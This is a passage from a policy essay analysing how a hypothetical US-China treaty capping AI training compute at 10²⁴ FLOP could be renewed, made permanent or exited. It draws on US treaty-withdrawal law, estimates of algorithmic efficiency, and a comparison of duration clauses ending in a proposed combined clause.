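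Nyarko's controls for subject reduce some of these problems, but they leave few treaties to compare with executive agreements in the subjects that matter most for AI. Presidents used treaties for 94 percent of extradition agreements but only 1 percent of defense agreements. The study also excludes the best-known American exits. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty dates from 1972, before the data begin, and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces and Open Skies treaties were still in force when the data end. *Congressional and Supreme Court Restraints on Treaty Termination* (Taheran, 2023) counts at least 12 major agreements that the first Trump administration left, including five treaties that the Senate had approved.

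Nyarko's study compares how agreements began, not how governments extended them. A compute cap that the Senate approved together with a continuation clause would count as a treaty, even if governments later renewed it without a vote. The results therefore give some reason to take an AI agreement to the Senate once, rather than rely on a statute or a political declaration, but they do not show that a second vote at renewal would make the agreement last longer.

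### Two thirds to enter, one person to leave

The Constitution sets out how the United States enters treaties but not how it leaves them. In recent practice, the requirements have been very unequal:

| Step | Who has to agree in the United States |
|---|---|
| Entering a treaty | The president and two thirds of the senators present |
| Continuing under an approved clause | The president, or nobody if the clause is automatic |
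| Leaving | The president |
| Leaving NATO, under a 2023 law | The president, plus either two thirds of the senators present or an act of Congress |

In the 19th century, Congress and the president generally shared the decision to leave a treaty, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Separation of Powers and NATO Withdrawal* (2026). In 1846, for example, Congress authorized the president to end an agreement with Britain on the joint occupation of Oregon. Secretary of State James Buchanan told the American envoy in London that it was the president's duty to conform to the will of Congress. President McKinley's administration was the first to act without Congress, when it ended parts of a commercial treaty with Switzerland in 1899, and over the following century it became normal for presidents to do so.

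The Supreme Court could have settled the matter in *Goldwater v. Carter* (1979). President Carter had decided to end a defense treaty with Taiwan as part of establishing relations with the government in Beijing. Congress had asked to be consulted before any such change but had not prohibited it. Senator Barry Goldwater and other members of Congress sued. A trial court ruled for them, but an appeals court ruled for Carter.

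The Supreme Court ordered the case dismissed without deciding who was right. Four justices, led by William Rehnquist, thought the dispute was a political question for Congress and the president to resolve. Justice Lewis Powell voted to dismiss on the narrower ground that Congress had not formally opposed the president. If it had, Powell wrote, the Court would have had a duty to decide. The treaty ended. Later courts have cited Rehnquist's opinion when dismissing similar cases.

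In December 2019, Congress required the administration to tell it 120 days before notifying other countries that the United States would leave the Open Skies Treaty. The Trump administration told Congress and the other countries on the same day in May 2020. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel defended this in *Congressionally Mandated Notice Period for Withdrawing from the Open Skies Treaty* (2020), which concluded that the waiting period interfered with the president's "exclusive authority to execute treaties and to conduct diplomacy."

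Earlier administrations had argued that a president could leave a treaty if Congress was silent. The 2020 opinion went further by treating the power to withdraw as exclusive, meaning that Congress cannot limit it even by passing a law. The European Leadership Network's *Open Skies* (2020) described the withdrawal as against the wishes of a majority in Congress, and suggested that the next Congress pass a resolution affirming American membership. Congress took no formal action.

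Making an agreement by statute would not clearly protect it from presidential withdrawal. Klehm (2020), in *OLC Releases Opinions on the President's Obligations Related to NAFTA*, reports that the Office of Legal Counsel concluded in 2018 that the president could lawfully leave the North American Free Trade Agreement, which both houses of Congress had approved.

### Whether Congress can keep a president in

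Congress answered the 2020 opinion with Section 1250A of a defense law passed in 2023. The section prohibits the president from suspending or leaving the North Atlantic Treaty, NATO's founding agreement, unless two thirds of the senators present consent or Congress passes an act allowing it. It also bars spending on an unauthorized withdrawal and requires the president to notify congressional committees at least 180 days before taking either step. It appears to be the first law to prohibit a president from withdrawing from a treaty unilaterally.

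The Congressional Research Service concluded in February 2026 that it is uncertain whether the law would hold. A challenge to a president who defied it would face three obstacles.

1. **A court must accept that the dispute is a legal one.** The Rehnquist opinion is an obstacle here, but in 2012 the Supreme Court held that judges should decide whether a statute on foreign affairs violates the president's powers. Section 1250A also supplies the formal opposition that Powell found missing in 1979.
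2. **Somebody must have the right to sue.** A plaintiff needs a specific injury, not a grievance shared by the whole public. Individual members of Congress have often failed this test. A suit authorized by a whole chamber would have a better chance, but Congress dropped a provision for such suits from the final law.
3. **The court must reject the claim of exclusive power.** A president who defies a statute can win only if the Constitution gives the power to the president alone. The Supreme Court found such a power in 2015 over the recognition of foreign governments, partly because the country needs to speak with one voice.

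Congress seems to have the better historical argument on the third point, since it helped decide withdrawals for a century and no administration had publicly claimed exclusive power before 2020. But in 2015 the Court gave little weight to cases in which presidents had chosen to cooperate with Congress, and looked instead for laws that directly contradicted a president. Section 1250A is the only such law on leaving treaties, and it is very new.

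A similar law for an AI agreement would face more trouble over the right to sue, because anyone who feared that ending a compute cap would lead to a catastrophe would share that fear with everyone else. A case that reached the Supreme Court could also easily outlast a four-month notice period. Taheran notes that a withdrawal is valid internationally as long as other countries receive notice from an authorized representative, such as the president. China could therefore treat the agreement as over while American judges were still considering whether the president had broken the law.

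Even if a court stopped a president from withdrawing from a treaty, it might not be able to make the president carry it out. The Congressional Research Service doubts that judges could make a president honor NATO's promise of mutual defense. A president forced to remain in an AI agreement could likewise stop pressing for inspections in China or overlook violations at home.

A domestic law would give the cap firmer protection. Leaving a treaty does not repeal the statutes connected with it, so if Congress had prohibited American companies from training above 10²⁴ FLOP, the prohibition would remain until Congress repealed it. But a law that applied only while the United States belonged to the agreement would lapse on withdrawal. Congress could prevent this by writing the law so that its cap followed the treaty's adjustments during membership and stayed at the last figure afterward. After withdrawal,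 companies would press for repeal, with the strong argument that their Chinese competitors were free to train larger models.

### The case for a separate vote on permanence

The democratic objection to continuing a cap without a vote is that a permanent limit on a major technology should get its own vote. Senators might approve a five-year cap as an emergency measure after a frightening incident. If it then became permanent, their decision would affect medicine, jobs and military power for people who were children at the time. Five years of experience would have shown some of the cap's drawbacks and whether safety research was progressing. Voters would have filled about two thirds of the Senate's seats again, but the new senators would have no say.

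Such a cap would also add to a trend away from treaties. *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements* (Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway, 2022) says the treaty process "has been dying a slow death for decades" as presidents turn to executive agreements and, increasingly, to nonbinding ones.

The legislature can approve the whole sequence at the start, including the later step that makes the agreement permanent, as the Senate did with the Non-Proliferation Treaty. This answers the concern about avoiding the legislature only if senators understand what they are approving. An AI agreement would therefore have to state when the cap becomes permanent, who could prevent that and how a country could leave afterward.

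This puts permanence to a democratic vote, but before most of the evidence exists. Legislatures accept that problem whenever they pass a law without an end date, because a later legislature can repeal it. Congress can similarly pass a later statute that overrides a treaty's effect on American companies. Under current practice, voters who wanted to end the cap would only need to elect a president who agreed with them. The objection is much stronger if leaving has severe consequences, as it would under the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft.

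The Senate could also hold an advisory vote before the first term ended, as it did in March 1995 before the Non-Proliferation Treaty became permanent. Senators would have to take a public position on the evidence, but the cap would continue even if only 60 of them supported extending it, seven short of the two thirds needed to approve a treaty.

### Staying in and getting out

Suppose a compute cap took effect at the end of January 2029 for five years and then continued indefinitely unless a party gave a year's notice, which it could do during those five years. The cap could continue past January 2034 without a vote in Congress, so 34 hostile senators could not block its extension. But a president who took office in January 2033 could also end the cap in January 2034 without a vote, by giving notice on the first day in office.

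Requiring the legislature to approve both extension and withdrawal would make leaving harder, but it would also bring back the second ratification fight that the clause was meant to avoid. Harold Koh, a former State Department legal adviser, has proposed a "mirror principle," under which leaving an agreement would require the same degree of legislative approval as entering it. If this principle applied only to withdrawal, it would favor the cap, which could continue without a vote but would need one to end. Section 1250A already treats US membership in NATO this way.

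Senators could write the same limit on presidential withdrawal into their approval of an AI agreement, but doing so might lose votes needed to approve it. Some senators would accept a potentially permanent cap only because they expected a future president to be able to withdraw. China would worry that a president could withdraw, and it could not count on the limit to prevent that until an American court had upheld such a rule.

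## The four designs applied to an AI agreement

The United States and China have begun regular talks about the risks of AI, but they have not agreed to any binding limit on its development. At their September 2026 summit, they set up a channel for alerting each other to serious incidents and a dialogue on "super intelligence," the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. Berkowitz pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other.

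In a speech on 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent outlined the dialogue's next steps, which include sharing methods for testing AI models (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen later that month. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026) describes an understanding that no major military operation should start without human involvement. Neither government has explained how this will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). In the same week, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centers abroad.

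Analysts interviewed for ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) thought the US and China were unlikely to cooperate substantially soon, because both governments see AI as central to their economic and military rivalry. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

Suppose these talks eventually went much further, and the United States, China and 58 other countries agreed to prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. The agreement takes effect on 31 January 2029 with a first term of five years. Its duration clause determines what happens when that term ends on 31 January 2034.

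### How a compute cap differs from a limit on warheads

New START's limit of 1,550 warheads stayed equally strict throughout the treaty's term, but a fixed compute cap would become less strict as algorithms improved, because developers could train more capable models with the same compute.

Estimates of how fast this happens vary widely. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and helped write its draft agreement. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a factor of 2 to 6. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates that models trained with a fixed amount of computation gain 0.1 to 1.6 units a year on a capability scale, with a median of about 0.4.

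A cap might itself slow these gains. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, reexamined an estimate that language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.5 times more efficient each year. They removed improvements from a small model and measured how much more computation it then needed. The improvements they tested had made the model less than 10 times more efficient, and they estimated that other improvements had contributed less than another factor of 10. For small models, the total gain was therefore less than 100-fold, or at most about 1.5-fold a year.

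Most of the remaining gain came from two changes that help large models more than small ones. Developers adopted the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and found a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. If efficiency gains depend on ever-larger training runs, limiting the size of those runs would slow the gains.

This is a good reason to doubt the highest estimates, but not a reason to expect progress to stop. Developers already have the transformer, and 10²⁴ FLOP is about a hundred million times the computation of the smallest runs Gundlach and colleagues used to compare designs. Companies can also make a model more capable by letting it reason for longer when it answers, which a cap on training does not restrict.

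The table assumes that each rate holds for five years. The last column uses a cluster of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, the largest that Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored. In 2029, that cluster would need about five years to train a model at the cap.

| Efficiency gain per year | What a 10²⁴ FLOP run in 2034 would have required in 2029 | Time 16 H100s would need in 2034 to match a 2029 model trained at the cap |
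|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 7.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 8 months |
| 2 times | 3.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 8 weeks |
| 3 times | 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 1 week |
| 6 times | 7.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 6 hours |
| 60 times | 7.8 × 10³² FLOP | 0.2 seconds |

The result in the bottom row is absurd, so progress could not continue at that rate for five years. But even the slowest rate weakens the cap more than sevenfold. At the middle rate, a university lab could do in a week what the agreement's drafters had thought would take it five years. Barnett concludes that governments would have to lower the cap, and that compute limits would probably stop working altogether if a single consumer graphics chip could train a dangerous model. Extending the agreement unchanged in 2034 would keep the same numerical cap, but it would restrict AI development less than it did when governments accepted it in 2029.

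AI also changes more in five years than nuclear arsenals did in 25. The two largest arsenals were about the same size in 1995 as in 1970, despite a peak in between. The computation used in the largest AI training runs has grown about fivefold a year, or roughly 3,000-fold in five years. A cap would stop that growth in training, but companies might keep buying chips to run existing models. If their total computing capacity grew at the same pace, a country that left in 2034 could attempt a training run 3,000 times larger than a country that left in 2029 could. A government that found the cap tolerable at the start could have a much stronger motive to leave by the end of the first term.

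Power is also distributed differently. Finke puts the United States about seven months ahead of China in AI. Scher and colleagues think that if only those two countries stopped, the next closest developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up. A cap could therefore achieve very little if either country rejected it, even if the other 58 members all voted for it.

### Year five under each design

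To compare the duration clauses fairly, we assume that every version lets a party leave on twelve months' notice, except that under the default-to-continue clause no departure can take effect during the first term. The fixed-term version lets the United States and China extend the cap for five years under a clause that the Senate has already approved. In the vote on permanence, a majority is 31 of the 60 parties.

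The parties could reach January 2034 in three situations:

- The major parties are content with the cap.
- The parties are deadlocked. Washington and Beijing are quarreling over inspections, no proposal can win enough support, and nobody gives notice.
- The United States or China wants out, having changed its mind that month, and gives notice on 31 January if it needs to.

| Design | Situation | In force on 1 February 2034 | Who had to vote or agree | When a party could be free |
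|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited duration | Content | The cap | Nobody | 12 months after notice |
| Unlimited duration | Deadlocked | The cap | Nobody | 12 months after notice |
| Unlimited duration | One leader wants out | The cap | Nobody | 31 January 2035 |
| Fixed term | Content | The cap, until 2039 | Both leading governments | 12 months after notice |
| Fixed term | Deadlocked | No cap | Nobody | At once |
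| Fixed term | One leader wants out | No cap | Nobody | At once |
| Majority vote on permanence | Content | The cap, permanently | At least 31 parties | 12 months after notice |
| Majority vote on permanence | Deadlocked | Open to dispute unless the text settles it | No option won 31 votes | At once or after 12 months |
| Majority vote on permanence | One leader wants out | The cap, permanently | At least 31 other parties | 31 January 2035 |
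| Default-to-continue clause | Content | The cap | Nobody | 12 months after notice |
| Default-to-continue clause | Deadlocked | The cap | Nobody | 12 months after notice |
| Default-to-continue clause | One leader wants out | The cap | Nobody | 31 January 2035 |

Every design works if the major parties are content. The fixed term does worst in a deadlock, because the cap ends even though neither leader has decided to end it. Governments could repair most treaties by agreeing on an extension a few months late, but that might be too late for a compute cap. A new data center with 100,000 H100s could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about seven hours. Barnett explains that a frontier model might need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The largest openly available models take up about a terabyte and fit on an ordinary hard drive. If a company trained a dangerous model during the gap, other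 countries could not verify that it had deleted every copy.

A simple majority vote does little good when one of the leading countries wants to leave. If outvoted, that country would withdraw a year later, and the cap would then bind mostly countries that could not have broken it anyway.

Unlimited duration and the default-to-continue clause have the same results in all three situations, but they differ in how a government can present the agreement to its legislature in 2029. It can describe the default clause as a five-year commitment that the country may leave afterward, but with unlimited duration it must defend a permanent one. Yet the permanent treaty would be easier to leave in its early years, since a party could give notice on the first day and be out in 2030.

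Wherever the table shows the cap in force, it is still 10²⁴ FLOP, and deadlocked governments could not agree to lower it. The treaty therefore has to both continue and lower the cap by default.

### A combined clause

The following clause puts these ideas together. It is an original construction for this comparison, not a proposal by any government or research group.

1. The cap binds every party from 31 January 2029. No party's departure may take effect before 31 January 2034.
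2. The agreement then renews every five years unless the parties end it under paragraph 3. Inspections continue for as long as the cap does, without a new mandate. After the first term, a party may leave at any time on twelve months' notice, which it may give during the first term, and does not have to state a reason.
3. The parties meet during the last year of each five-year period. A majority of all parties that includes both the United States and China may make the agreement permanent. From then on, a party may leave only over extraordinary events and must first give up its large chip clusters. The same majority may raise the cap or end the agreement. If there is no such majority, paragraph 2 continues to apply.
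4. The cap starts at 10²⁴ FLOP and falls to a third of its previous level each year, but never below 10²² FLOP. A technical body may choose a different figure between those limits and may require inspections of smaller clusters. If the United States or China vetoes its figure, the scheduled one applies.
5. A state that ratifies the agreement consents in advance to everything in paragraphs 1 to 4. None of these steps requires another ratification.

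The cap would continue without the vote in paragraph 3, so the vote changes the exit terms instead, making it harder to leave. If the major parties were content in 2033, the United States, China and at least 29 others could accept the stricter terms without any legislature having to approve the decision. In a deadlock, the agreement would renew on the same terms and the parties would meet again in 2038. A leader that wanted out could vote against permanence, which would keep the easier exit terms, and then leave on a year's notice.

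Paragraph 3 also gives the other 58 countries leverage. The United States and China might each want to make it harder for the other to leave, but they would need 29 more votes. In return, other members could ask for dated promises on sharing the benefits of AI, the kind of dated promise that critics of a permanent Non-Proliferation Treaty wished they had secured. They could refuse their votes without putting the cap at risk. They would lose this leverage if either the United States or China preferred to keep its own exit easy.

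Under paragraph 4, the cap would fall to about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP by January 2033 and reach the minimum of 10²² a year later, on the day the first term ended. A cluster of 16 H100s could perform 10²² FLOP in 18 days, so inspectors would need access to smaller clusters well before the cap reached its minimum.

The technical body's job is deliberately narrow. Finke considers giving a council of experts a broader question, such as how likely AI would be to cause human extinction within 25 years if the limits ended. Governments might reject the council's answer because they weighed the risks differently or were more willing to take chances. Measuring how much computation a given capability requires is also difficult, as the range of estimates shows, but a wrong answer would be easier to detect and correct the following year.

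A falling cap cannot offset efficiency gains indefinitely. If efficiency kept tripling each year after 2034, a cap held at 10²² FLOP would start to weaken again. Barnett thinks governments would probably need to restrict some AI research for restraint to last more than a few months. Those restrictions would be much less effective if AI systems could do the research themselves, because inspectors could not rely on interviewing human researchers.

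Finke also mentions the possibility of restricting what AI systems can do rather than how much computation developers use to train them. An agreement could, for example, prohibit systems that can copy themselves and operate independently. Better algorithms would not weaken such a rule, but nobody has yet defined these capabilities in a way that developers could not get around.

### What the clause rests on and what would break it

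Each part of the clause has some basis in earlier treaties, but none of those treaties combined all the parts.

| Part of the clause | Closest precedent | What has no precedent | What would break it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No exit in the first term | Washington Naval Treaty; US-Japan Security Treaty | Closing the exit on a technology that changes this quickly | A party that stops complying instead of leaving |
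| Renewal by default | China-Russia friendship treaty | Renewing a limit on something both leading powers want to develop | An American reservation limited to five years, or notice from either leader |
| Later vote on permanence | Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1995 | Giving two named countries a veto over permanence, and making exit harder afterward | A Senate condition on how the president may vote |
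| Adjustable cap | Montreal Protocol | A limit that must fall just to have the same effect | An American law that contains a fixed figure |
| One ratification | New START's extension in 2021; Non-Proliferation Treaty | Approving all of these steps at once | An official's promise that the Senate will vote again |

The voting rule in paragraph 3 is borrowed from a different part of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which an amendment needs the approval of all five nuclear powers. But an amendment must also be ratified, and the treaty's members never used the amendment rule to decide how long the treaty would last. The stricter exit terms come from MIRI's draft and have never been in force.

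The clause could survive some Senate conditions. If senators prohibited the president from voting for permanence without the consent of two thirds of the Senate, thirty-four senators could block permanence for every party, but the cap would still renew under paragraph 2. A reservation limiting American participation to five years would do far more damage, because it would give China good reason to reject the whole agreement.

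Senators would also have to accept in 2029 that an international body could change a limit on American companies. The range in paragraph 4 would reassure some of them, because it sets the strictest cap the body could impose. But if Congress wrote a fixed limit of 10²⁴ FLOP into American law, companies could legally train models in 2034 with 100 times the computation the treaty allowed.

Withdrawal by the United States or China would break the agreement. The other 59 parties would still be bound, but the remaining leader would probably give notice within days. Drafters could let the parties vote on permanence in 2031, so that the stricter exit terms might already apply if a president who took office in January 2033 wanted to withdraw. But the parties would then have only two years of experience with the cap, and the president who agreed to permanence would be making it harder for the next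 president to leave.
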